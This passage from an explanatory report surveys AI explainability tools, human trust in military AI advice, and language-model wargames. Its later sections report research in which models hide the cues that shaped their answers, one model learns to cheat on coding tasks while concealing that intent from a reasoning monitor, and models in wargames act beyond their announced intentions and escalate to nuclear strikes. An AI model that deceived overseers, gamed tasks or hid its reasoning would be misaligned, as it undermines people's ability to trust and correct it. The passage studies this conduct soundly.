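Derivatives also miss anything that has already had its full effect. Suppose the tank score equals the engine's heat up to a value of 1 and stays at 1 above that. At a heat of 2 the derivative is zero, so the engine is black on the map, although the score would be zero without it. A method called integrated gradients deals with this by fading the picture in from a baseline, usually a black image. It averages the derivative along the way and multiplies it by the pixel's difference from the baseline. Here the derivative is 1 for the first half of the way and 0 for the second, so the engine gets a value of 0.5 × 2 = 1, the amount by which it raised the score.

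The black baseline is a problem in radar pictures because a vehicle's shadow is nearly black. A pixel that matches the baseline gets no credit, even if the network used the shadow to identify the vehicle. Bauer and colleagues therefore advise caution with any claim about shadows.

Grad-CAM, another common method, takes the derivatives with respect to the outputs of the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Each filter in that layer produces a coarse grid of outputs. The software averages the derivatives over each grid to get a weight for the filter, multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together, and sets negative totals to zero. If two filters have weights of 2 and −1, a cell where their outputs are 3 and 1 gets 5, and a cell where their outputs are 1 and 4 gets −2, which becomes zero. The software then enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the picture, producing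 a blurred heat map.

### A Shapley value for three regions

The Shapley value requires no derivatives. The software hides parts of the picture, runs the network again and sees what happens to the score.

With vehicle, shadow and clutter as the three regions, eight combinations are possible, and an invented network might give these scores for the right label:

| Visible regions | Score |
|---|---|
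| None | 0 |
| Vehicle | 5 |
| Shadow | 1 |
| Clutter | 2 |
| Vehicle and shadow | 9 |
| Vehicle and clutter | 10 |
| Shadow and clutter | 4 |
| All three | 12 |

The Shapley value averages over the six orders in which the regions can appear. In each order, a region's contribution is the rise in the score at the moment it appears:

| Order | Vehicle | Shadow | Clutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, shadow, clutter | 5 | 4 | 3 |
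| Vehicle, clutter, shadow | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Shadow, vehicle, clutter | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| Shadow, clutter, vehicle | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| Clutter, vehicle, shadow | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Clutter, shadow, vehicle | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| **Average** | **7** | **2** | **3** |

The averages are the Shapley values. They add up to the full score of 12, and clutter accounts for a quarter of it. The values depend on what the software puts in place of a hidden region. Li and colleagues used weak random noise instead of black, because black would look like more shadow.

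Calculating exact Shapley values means running the network on every combination of hidden and visible regions. Three regions take eight runs, and each additional region doubles the number. A picture of 128 by 128 has 16,384 pixels, so nobody can calculate exact values for single pixels. SHAP, the best-known family of tools, approximates them. One version groups the pixels into patches, hides patches at random and fits a simple linear formula to the resulting scores. Bauer and colleagues found its maps noisy on radar pictures, partly because many patches covered parts of both the vehicle and the ground.

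### What the tools found in radar classifiers

The best military case for these tools is that they can expose shortcut learning in radar recognition. Heiligers and Huizing used Grad-CAM to find that a network relied on clutter for six of ten vehicle types. Shaya reports that the network was right 97.6% of the time, so its accuracy did not reveal the problem.

The Shapley values that Li and colleagues computed came closer to identifying a cause. For one network, the vehicle itself contributed negatively for the four types that stood out least from the ground, so covering the vehicle with noise would on average have raised the right label's score. This suggests that brightness was one of the clues, and clutter's smaller share after the researchers evened out the brightness supports that. The researchers also measured how much two regions add together beyond what each adds alone. This bonus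 was largest for vehicle and clutter in seven of the eight networks, which suggests that the networks had learned combinations such as "this outline on this grass".

*Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022), a conference paper in the Fraunhofer research organisation's collection, reaches the opposite conclusion on the same benchmark. It reports that a network trained on MSTAR classified vehicles using only the vehicle itself, and that "the clutter plays no role in it". It also used Grad-CAM, along with SHAP and LIME, a tool that fits a simple formula to the network's outputs on altered copies of one picture. Both findings could be true, since they concern different networks. But a heat map that highlights the vehicle doesn't prove that the ground is irrelevant, and the masking experiments on other networks make it hard to believe that the ground is irrelevant in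 general.

Different explanation tools can give different results for the same network. Bauer and colleagues applied nine attribution methods to their six networks, which had learned from simulated radar pictures and were between 87% and 94% accurate on real ones. For a cargo lorry, all nine maps from one network had the same bright dot at the tip of the vehicle, which is encouraging. The researchers then tested how faithful the maps were on 400 pictures by hiding sets of pixels and checking whether the network's score fell more when the map had marked those pixels as important. One method's maps seemed faithful for only two of the six networks, while another's seemed faithful for all six. The second method works by hiding small squares and recording the change in the score, which is close to what the test does, so part of its success comes from that similarity. The basic saliency map did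 poorly on the test for every network.

### Maps that ignore the network

A map can also look convincing while containing almost no information about the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output back to the input, and comparing the maps before and after. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network learned, so a map that explained why the trained network classified an image as "bird" should change.

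The basic saliency map and Grad-CAM changed when the network's weights changed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced nearly the same maps. Integrated gradients fell in between. Its pattern of positive and negative contributions broke down almost at once, but a person could still make out the bird, because the method multiplies by the pixel values and so the picture's outlines still show. In a further test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks had to memorise. Maps from integrated gradients still showed the object's shape, and the researchers thought an analyst could mistake them for legitimate explanations.

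Adebayo and colleagues found that the insensitive maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that draws the outlines in a picture without any training. Because an edge detector would also outline a tank, a map that highlights the tank's outline can easily mislead an analyst into concluding that the network found the tank.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) cites work by Yona and Greenfeld showing that the test's result depends on the data, so researchers can't rank methods by this test alone. A map that depends on the weights can still mislead in other ways.

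### Formal limits

Some of these failures follow from mathematics. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions it assigns to features add up to the difference between the network's output and its output at the baseline. It is linear if it treats each feature separately whenever the network does. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, which people often cite as reasons to trust these tools.

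For example, two networks might score an object by its heat alone, both giving 0 to a cold object and 1 to an object at heat 0.8. One network's score keeps rising with heat, while the other's peaks at heat 0.7 and then falls, because very hot objects in its training data were fires. A complete method must give heat a contribution of 1 − 0 = 1 for both networks, so a user who sees "heat: +1" can't tell whether slightly more heat would raise or lower the score. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for networks of even moderate complexity, a user of any complete and linear method can't be sure of doing better than random guessing on such questions. The same limit applies to whether the network responds to a feature at all, which is what someone looking for a shortcut wants to know.

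The theorem covers the worst case over all networks of a certain richness, so it doesn't prove that SHAP misleads about a particular radar classifier. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average in tests on eight ordinary datasets. They propose instead deciding what one wants to know and querying the network repeatedly. For example, an analyst can test whether the classifier depends on the ground by changing the ground many times and recording the outputs. This takes more computing than a heat map but measures what the analyst wants to know.

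Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe a different problem, which arises when two features nearly always occur together. Suppose engine heat and exhaust smoke are equally good clues. One training run may produce a network that relies more on heat, while another run with a different random start produces one that relies more on smoke. A ranking of the clues that stays the same for both networks must either be wrong about one of them or rank the clues as tied. The researchers checked the proof by computer, and they report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. This is a preprint by independent researchers, and much of its quantitative work concerns decision trees on tables of data, so the 68% shouldn't be applied to image networks. But the argument applies wherever retraining can shift reliance from one clue to another. An army that retrains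 its detector every month could get a different main reason for the same answers each time.

### DARPA's programme

DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, funded eleven teams to build systems that produced explanations of their own behaviour, and another group to study the psychology of explanation. The teams worked on two kinds of task. In one, an analyst had to decide which of a system's findings in pictures, video or other data to pursue. In the other, which was mostly done in simulation, an operator had to decide when to rely on an autonomous system. The teams had to test their explanations on people as well as on the networks.

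According to Sheh and Monteath, some teams inspected a trained network, for example through its derivatives, while others trained the network to produce explanations along with its answers. Even with the second approach, an explanation and its answer were not guaranteed to come from the same operations, though they might share some intermediate steps.

Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) report in *DARPA's explainable AI (XAI) program* that users preferred systems that gave explanations, and that explanations helped most when the system was wrong. They helped less with easy tasks, and explanations that took much effort to read could make people perform worse. No single technique suited every task and user. People who had helped to run the programme wrote this summary, but the findings are not flattering enough to suggest much bias. The programme produced a public collection of software tools,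 but not a general method for finding out why a deep network gave an answer.

### Inside a language model

Heat maps are of little use for a ten-page draft plan, so language model researchers have tried to identify what the models' neurons represent. A single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. Researchers commonly address this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express the outputs of many neurons as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a long list.

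Suppose a model has two neurons, and the autoencoder's list of features contains "ship" (1, 0), "river" (0, 1) and "bridge" (0.7, 0.7). If both neurons output 1.4, the autoencoder could describe this as 1.4 of ship plus 1.4 of river, or as 2 of bridge. Its training penalises the total amount of all features, which is 2.8 for the first description and 2 for the second, so it uses bridge. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts in which it is strongest, then test the name by turning the feature up or down and watching what the model writes.

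In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted up to 34 million features from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers amplified this feature enough, the model generated replies written as if it were the bridge.

A year later, researchers could trace some chains of features. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model activated features for Texas before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a heat map, because they changed the supposed cause and got the predicted effect. But the method gave them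 satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, most of which were short.

The features have also disappointed in practice. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that a simple classifier using a model's neurons directly was better at spotting harmful requests than one using features from a sparse autoencoder. All of this work comes from companies studying models that they or their competitors sell, and the largest experiments require access to model weights, which an army may not have.

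### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models now write out their reasoning in plain English before they answer. This reasoning may not describe what produced the answer, even though to a staff officer it looks like the explanation that image networks lack.

Lindsey and colleagues found a small case where a model's account of its reasoning didn't match its computation. Claude added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out the last digit. When asked how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Sheh and Monteath would call this a post-hoc rationalisation, an explanation made without the information that drove the decision. They observe that much human explanation is similar.

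In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested on a larger scale whether models' written reasoning reveals what drives their answers. They showed two models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models began to favour A on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their written reasoning justified the wrong answers with arguments about the question and hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

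Newer models trained specifically on long reasoning are only somewhat better. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and the rates may differ for the models armed forces use now. But a prompt that reveals which plan the general prefers is a similar hint, and someone reading the resulting assessment might not be able to tell that it had influenced the model.

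A model's written reasoning can still expose problems. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had one model read another's reasoning on programming tasks, and it caught far more cheating than a monitor that saw only the actions. When the researchers penalised the model doing the tasks for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing down the intention. Reasoning that shows no sign of a problem is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one.

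An officer can also check whether the stated reasons are true. If a draft plan avoids a road because the bridge is down, someone can check the bridge. To learn whether the bridge was the reason for the recommendation, the officer can tell the model that the bridge is intact and run it again, preferably several times, since the answers vary. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of repeated querying for feature attribution, and it works without access to the weights.

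### Hybrids of networks and rules

Another response is to let a neural network do less. Hagos and Rawat argue that hybrids could combine the network's ability to learn from raw data with the transparency of written rules, and they expect better threat detection and faster tactical decisions. Their general formula is

y = g(f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), z)

where f is the familiar neuron, z is a rule or a fact from outside, and g combines the two. They also describe designs built around a knowledge graph, a network of named things and the relations between them, such as which units operate which vehicles.

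For example, a detector might report a tank with confidence 0.9 at a spot where the map shows water ten metres deep. Given a rule that tanks don't stand in deep water, g would reduce the confidence to zero, and the log would record that rule. An inspector can read and dispute that step. The original 0.9 is still unexplained, so on dry land, where the rule never applies, the hybrid is as opaque as the detector alone.

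Designers can make less of the decision opaque by training the network to identify parts, such as tracks, a turret or a gun, and using a simple formula to get the final label from them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tested this on birds and knee X-rays in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their models were about as accurate as ordinary networks on the X-rays and slightly less accurate on the birds. A person could also correct a wrongly identified part and get a better final answer. However, people had to label every part in the training pictures as well as the object. This would add a lot of work for radar pictures, where labelling whole vehicles already takes months.

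If the designers skip those labels and train on the final answer alone, the parts may not mean what their names suggest. For example, the rule "report a tank if the object has tracks and a gun" can give the correct final report, which is all that training rewards, even if the network has swapped the two parts or its "gun" neuron responds to wet grass. Marconato, Teso and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call these errors reasoning shortcuts and show that networks can satisfy the rules perfectly with the wrong concepts. The log could read "tracks: yes, gun: yes, report tank" for a lorry on a wet field.

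People have to write rules, keep them consistent and foresee the exceptions, and symbolic AI stalled on this work in the 1980s. For example, a rule that tanks are never in deep water would miss tanks fording a river with a snorkel, and a crew that knew the rule could use it to hide.

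## Experiments on how people use a network's advice

An officer who can't find out why a network classified a vehicle as a tank still has to accept or reject the answer. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it even when it is right. Neither is specific to neural networks, and the best-known military example of each involves a rule-based system.

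### Vincennes and Patriot

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) use the case in *What is Human in Judgment?* to illustrate algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgement. Their one-sentence account doesn't establish that the crew distrusted Aegis. A crew too busy to take in what the system displayed would also have fired, and training to trust software wouldn't have helped them.

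*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the opposite error, trusting a machine too much. In 2003, two accidents with the Patriot missile system killed three people after failures in its automated tracking and its identification of friendly aircraft. Both people and machines failed, and relying on the automated settings was established practice. If a procedure requires operators to trust a machine more than they should, much of the fault lies with whoever wrote the procedure, and experiments on individuals can't detect that kind of fault.

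### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to an online experiment. Of these, 236 completed it, for a tiny amount of course credit. They had to tell friendly from enemy aircraft in pictures by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer and part of the aircraft was hidden.

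In most rounds, the cadets received advice after their first answer and could then keep or change that answer. The text attributed the advice to an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in testing. Neither adviser existed, and the researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

For comparison, the researchers used 702 people who had done the same task in 2022 as part of a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. They chose participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

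To separate good reliance from bad, the researchers looked at AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Participants "followed" the advice if they changed their first answer to match it. This gives four possible outcomes, and the table combines the two that the researchers count as correct.

| Outcome | What the person did | Cadets | Public |
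|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Algorithm aversion | Did not follow right advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Correct use or correct rejection | Followed right advice, or did not follow wrong advice | 51.7% | 45.9% |

These are shares of all the rounds counted, 516 for the cadets and 1,592 for the public. Automation bias could not occur in the many rounds where the advice was right, so Kahn and colleagues also analysed the rounds with wrong advice separately, adjusting for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge of and trust in AI. Cadets followed the wrong advice in 8.3% of these rounds (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the public in 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%).

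The true gap between cadets and the public may be wider. In a choice between two answers, wrong advice can only mislead someone whose first answer was right. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public 52%. If each group's first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, wrong advice turned about 11% of the cadets' right answers into wrong ones, and 35% of the public's.

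#### The doubtful figure for aversion

The aversion figures are much less reliable. A cadet who answered correctly and then received advice that agreed had nothing to change, so by the paper's definition that cadet did not "follow" right advice. Kahn and colleagues say they selected rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but their totals appear to include rounds in which it agreed. The 236 cadets did 1,180 easier rounds, and about 44% of all rounds had AI advice, so roughly 520 easier rounds would have had it, whether it agreed or not. The total in the results is 516, which is close to that estimate, and the public's total fits the same calculation.

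Many of the responses counted as averse therefore probably came from people who kept a correct first answer. The paper concludes that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, but this comparison has the same problem. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. The experiment provides useful evidence about automation bias but very little about aversion.

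#### Two rates of switching

The paper also gives two sets of figures for how often people changed their answers. In its summary tables, the final answer differed from the first in 14% of cadets' rounds with advice and 23% of the public's, counting easy and hard rounds and both advisers. When the paper compares the different kinds of advice, it instead gives a "mean switching rate" of 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public, without explaining why these figures are about half as large. On either measure, cadets changed their answers roughly 40% less often than the public.

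By the lower measure, cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was supposedly well tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to them. The public's rate barely changed with either description. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets respond to evidence of reliability. But the only evidence was a sentence on the screen, and because the researchers had randomised the advice, the "well tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. Cadets might therefore respond to a claim in a contractor's brochure as they would to a real test report.

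#### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped the cadets, though they say they can't prove it. Defense One (2026) went further, reporting that cadets "can be trained to be more appropriately skeptical" of AI, but Kahn and colleagues' study didn't test any training. In the adjusted analysis, neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who followed wrong advice, and the gap between cadets and the public remained. The cause may therefore be something the study didn't measure. For example, future officers may have tried harder at a military task than members of a survey panel did.

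The two samples also differ in ways unrelated to training. The surveys took place three years apart, and chatbots became common in between. The cadets were volunteers from one American institution, and 72% were men, compared with 43% of the public sample. The public's practice score of 52% is barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses no accuracy by following advice that might be more accurate.

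Misidentifying an aircraft in the experiment put no lives at risk, and participants didn't use the adviser long enough to grow used to it. The short exposure matters because a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has seen a detector identify 500 vehicles correctly may stop checking its results.

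The experiment also couldn't test for errors of omission, which happen when people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, an analyst might not look for a tank because the software didn't flag one.

### The curve in the nine-country survey

The full 2022 survey covered about 1,000 adults in each country, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants changed their answers in 23% of rounds with advice. They switched most often for a human when the adviser was supposedly well tested, but more often for an AI when the adviser was still in testing. Self-confidence also affected how often people switched. With AI advice, people who got every practice round wrong changed more than 25% of their answers, while those with a perfect practice score changed 18%.

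Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that the probability of switching after AI advice varied with people's background in AI. They gave each participant a score between 0 and 1 for knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. In their statistical model, the probability of switching was 20% at the lowest score, rose to 25%, then dropped to 16% at the highest. They conclude that people with no background in AI tend to be averse to it, people with a little tend to over-rely on it, and people with a lot come closer to relying on it appropriately.

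The 16% at the end of that curve is an extrapolation. The published coefficients place it at a score of 1, but the highest score in the summary table was 0.86, where the model gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background in AI. The coefficients put the peak at a score of about 0.42, but the curve counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so its peak isn't necessarily the point of greatest over-reliance. Some separate evidence suggests that knowledge helps. Among people with little confidence in their own ability, accuracy rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

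Kahn and colleagues argue that the West Point cadets did better because they were further along this curve, with an average score of 0.41 compared with 0.25 for the matched public. But the model's curve peaks at almost exactly 0.41, so by this reasoning the cadets should have switched more often than almost anyone. In the unadjusted averages, the peak comes earlier, at around 0.2, which fits their argument better. They also weighted the parts of the score differently in the later study, though the cadets would still average about 0.39 under the earlier weights. The curve is therefore a poor basis for deciding how much AI training an officer needs.

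### Attitudes, strikes and simulated gunfire

Surveys of military attitudes suggest a similar mixture of interest and caution. Kahn and colleagues summarise surveys by Paul Lushenko, one of them with Robert Sparrow, in which American military samples trusted AI in theory but held conservative views about its proper use and oversight. Similarly, a larger share of the West Point cadets than of the public saw many beneficial uses for AI, but slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans. Among the public, agreement exceeded disagreement by 27 percentage points. An officer's stated trust may still be a poor guide to behaviour, because in the adjusted analysis it didn't predict who would follow wrong advice.

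*Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested people on a higher-stakes decision, whether to approve a military strike. Its researchers built a replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The difference was larger when a strike would cause high collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

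The result is good evidence against the assumption that military personnel will defer to any machine. It is harder to tell whether their caution was a mistake. Participants approved strikes less often on the software's advice than on a human's, but this difference doesn't show how many strikes they should have approved. If people trust intelligence officers too much, their greater scepticism towards the software could be the better judgement. Participants also knew that no strike would follow, and some may have been more careful than usual because they knew researchers were watching.

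An Australian experiment found no effect in either direction. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers to operate a simulated remote weapon that protected a reconnaissance team. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which an actor approached or walked past, carrying, for example, a rifle or a camera. The trainees were allowed to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of these labels were deliberately wrong.

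Neither right nor wrong labels made a detectable difference to the decisions. Dobos and colleagues think the trainees trusted their own eyes enough to give the labels little weight. But the sample was small. If the 972 decisions were split evenly between right labels, wrong labels and no label, and four in five decisions were correct, the experiment could have missed a difference of up to about 6 percentage points. The task was also easy to judge by eye, since a viewer can often see whether a man is holding a rifle. An analyst looking at a grainy radar picture of a lorry between trees has much less evidence to set against a wrong label.

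### Whether explanations help

Explanation tools such as heat maps should help people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. It isn't enough for a tool to make people accept more of both. For example, a hypothetical officer might have to decide whether to accept each of 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Total accepted |
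|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Explanation that only makes the system look competent | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 72 | 4 | 76 |

Both explanations reduce algorithm aversion equally, but the one that only makes the system look competent also increases automation bias. In targeting, accepting the six additional wrong recommendations could lead to six strikes on civilians. If a study measured only total acceptance, the explanation that increases automation bias would score higher, because accepted wrong recommendations would count in its favor.

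In the Israeli study, more detailed information eliminated the difference in approval between recommendations from software and those from human officers. The abstract also reports that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations. This is encouraging, but a higher approval rate is an improvement only if the recommendations deserved approval. The finding also may not carry over to heat maps, because officers can't compare a heat map with other intelligence as they can the details of a particular strike.

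Civilian studies give mixed results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviews studies of people who used AI to analyse data in fields such as medicine and education. In some, people who were shown evidence against a recommendation felt better informed and spent longer considering it, while in others the evidence only added to their mental workload. One study found that a description of a model's training data, known biases and intended use reduced automation bias, but others found no effect. Explanations made people more confident in their conclusions with one system but increased people's doubts with another.

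The effort an explanation demands may account for some of these contradictions. According to Ziadeh and Knoche, overloaded users either follow the machine to save effort or stop using it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that both simplistic and very demanding explanations could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. The most effective designs made users engage critically with the output and verify it independently.

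#### Experts doing their own work

Ziadeh and Knoche also compared studies that looked for automation bias, of which nine found it and four did not. The counts are approximate because their list of nine includes one study twice and the groups they divide it into add up to ten. Five of the studies that found bias used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had no stake in the decisions and an incentive to finish quickly. Two tested people with relevant expertise on tasks unlike their real work. The three that tested experts on their own kind of work found much weaker evidence of bias, and the four that found none also used experts and realistic tasks.

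This pattern suggests that experiments on the general public exaggerate how much trained analysts would defer to a network. But the comparison isn't controlled. Most of the studies that found bias also asked people to predict the future from incomplete data, and people tend to rely more on AI when a task is harder. An image analyst who identifies vehicles every day resembles the experts in these studies, but has less expertise to fall back on if the software predicts which building a commander will visit next week. Long hours of searching images may also increase automation bias, as tired users look only at what the software has highlighted.

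Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on AI when they see its recommendation before forming a view of their own, and that they use its advice more appropriately and decide more accurately when they commit to a view first. Participants in the West Point experiment always answered before they received advice, so the experiment may understate the bias of an operator whose screen opens with a box already drawn around the target. Software could hide the box until the analyst has recorded a judgement, but analysts would then have to examine every picture themselves, which would lose much of the time the network was supposed to save.

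## Simulated crises in which language models choose

Every aircraft in the West Point experiment was either friendly or hostile, so the researchers could count how often cadets followed wrong advice. If a staff officer asks a language model whether to answer a blockade with sanctions or air strikes, nobody can mark the reply in the same way. Experts disagree about such choices beforehand, and a crisis happens only once, so nobody learns how the other choice would have turned out.

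Armed forces want language models to help with planning. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites a press report that in July 2023 the Pentagon was testing five language models as planners in a simulated conflict. Researchers also test models in simulated crises, or wargames, because they can repeat a rare event as often as they like. Even without known correct answers, they can look for answers that change when only the wording does, or that stay the same when something important changes. They can also compare the models with human experts, though the experts might be wrong too.

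### The wargames of 2024

Rivera and colleagues designed a game in which eight copies of one language model each ran an invented country for 14 simulated days. Every day, each copy picked from 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes, and another model summarised the consequences. All five models tested showed some form of escalation, most of them even in a scenario that began without a conflict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and hard to predict. No people played the game, so the results can't show whether eight officials with the same options would have kept the peace.

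For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts in 48 teams. In their scenario, a swarm of Chinese militia boats confronts an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. They then learned that the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and had to plan the next step. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, each writing the discussion for a whole team.

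The teams could choose from 21 actions. For 16 of them, GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the experts in how often it chose the action. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. With 48 human teams, the study could have missed moderate differences. Where the models differed from the experts, they weren't always more warlike. In the first half of the game, all three were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the new weapon do the targeting.

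Like the experts, the models changed their choices when China's reaction turned from calm to hostile. But they failed to choose significantly differently when the players were described as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths." GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when the researchers added the president's priorities to the briefing. This result is hard to judge because the priorities included avoiding escalation but listed it last, with protecting American lives first.

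### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely modelled on the Cold War superpowers, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and separately chose what it would actually do, from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Both sides moved at the same time.

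Payne could measure how often the models' actions matched their announcements because the two were separate. They matched in 75% of GPT-5.2's turns, 72% of Claude's and 50% of Gemini's. Claude nearly always did what it had announced when the action was mild, but 70% of its actions in the middle of the scale went further than announced. Payne calls this deliberate deception and quotes Claude's private reasoning, though such reasoning is weak evidence of what caused a choice.

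The games with a deadline had quite different winners from those without one. The table leaves out the three games in which a model played against itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most when a deadline was added. In a typical game without a deadline, it went no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, but with one it went as far as threatening the enemy's cities. An army that had tested it only without deadlines would have concluded that it was restrained, perhaps too restrained to be useful.

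These percentages come from only a few games. If deadlines made no difference and Claude's eight wins fell at random among its 12 games, a split at least this uneven would happen about 6% of the time. The same is true of GPT-5.2's six wins. The two results aren't independent, because Claude won all three of its open-ended games against GPT-5.2 and lost all three with a deadline.

The deadline games also had different scenarios. In one, the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack, and in another it was plotting to overthrow the government. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. However, GPT-5.2 also won both of its games over mineral deposits, which had a deadline but no threat to the country's survival, and it escalated as far as nuclear strikes. This makes it more plausible that the deadline itself had an effect.

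#### Why no model backed down

Eight of the 30 options were forms of accommodation or withdrawal, starting with a symbolic gesture, and Payne found that no model ever chose any of them. Payne calls this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may have made the models able to escalate but not to give in.

The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation for why the models conceded nothing. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that made a concession therefore normally lost territory unless its opponent conceded more. The scenario texts also discouraged concessions. According to one, backing down would look like weakness, and according to the one about an imminent attack, success required "decisive nuclear action". People trying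 to win this game might not have conceded anything either.

The count also depends on how one option is classified. The models chose "Return to Start Line" 45 times, or in about 7% of their actions. This option sends all forces back to their positions before the crisis. Payne classes it as the status quo, but a side that had taken territory would probably consider it a withdrawal.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games, but this figure is probably slightly too high because it includes threats against cities, which rank above limited strikes on the escalation scale. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally raising a nuclear-level action by one to three steps. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and several tactical strikes in the other. Choosing an action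 just below all-out war therefore gives little protection against accidental escalation.

### The same questions, asked five times

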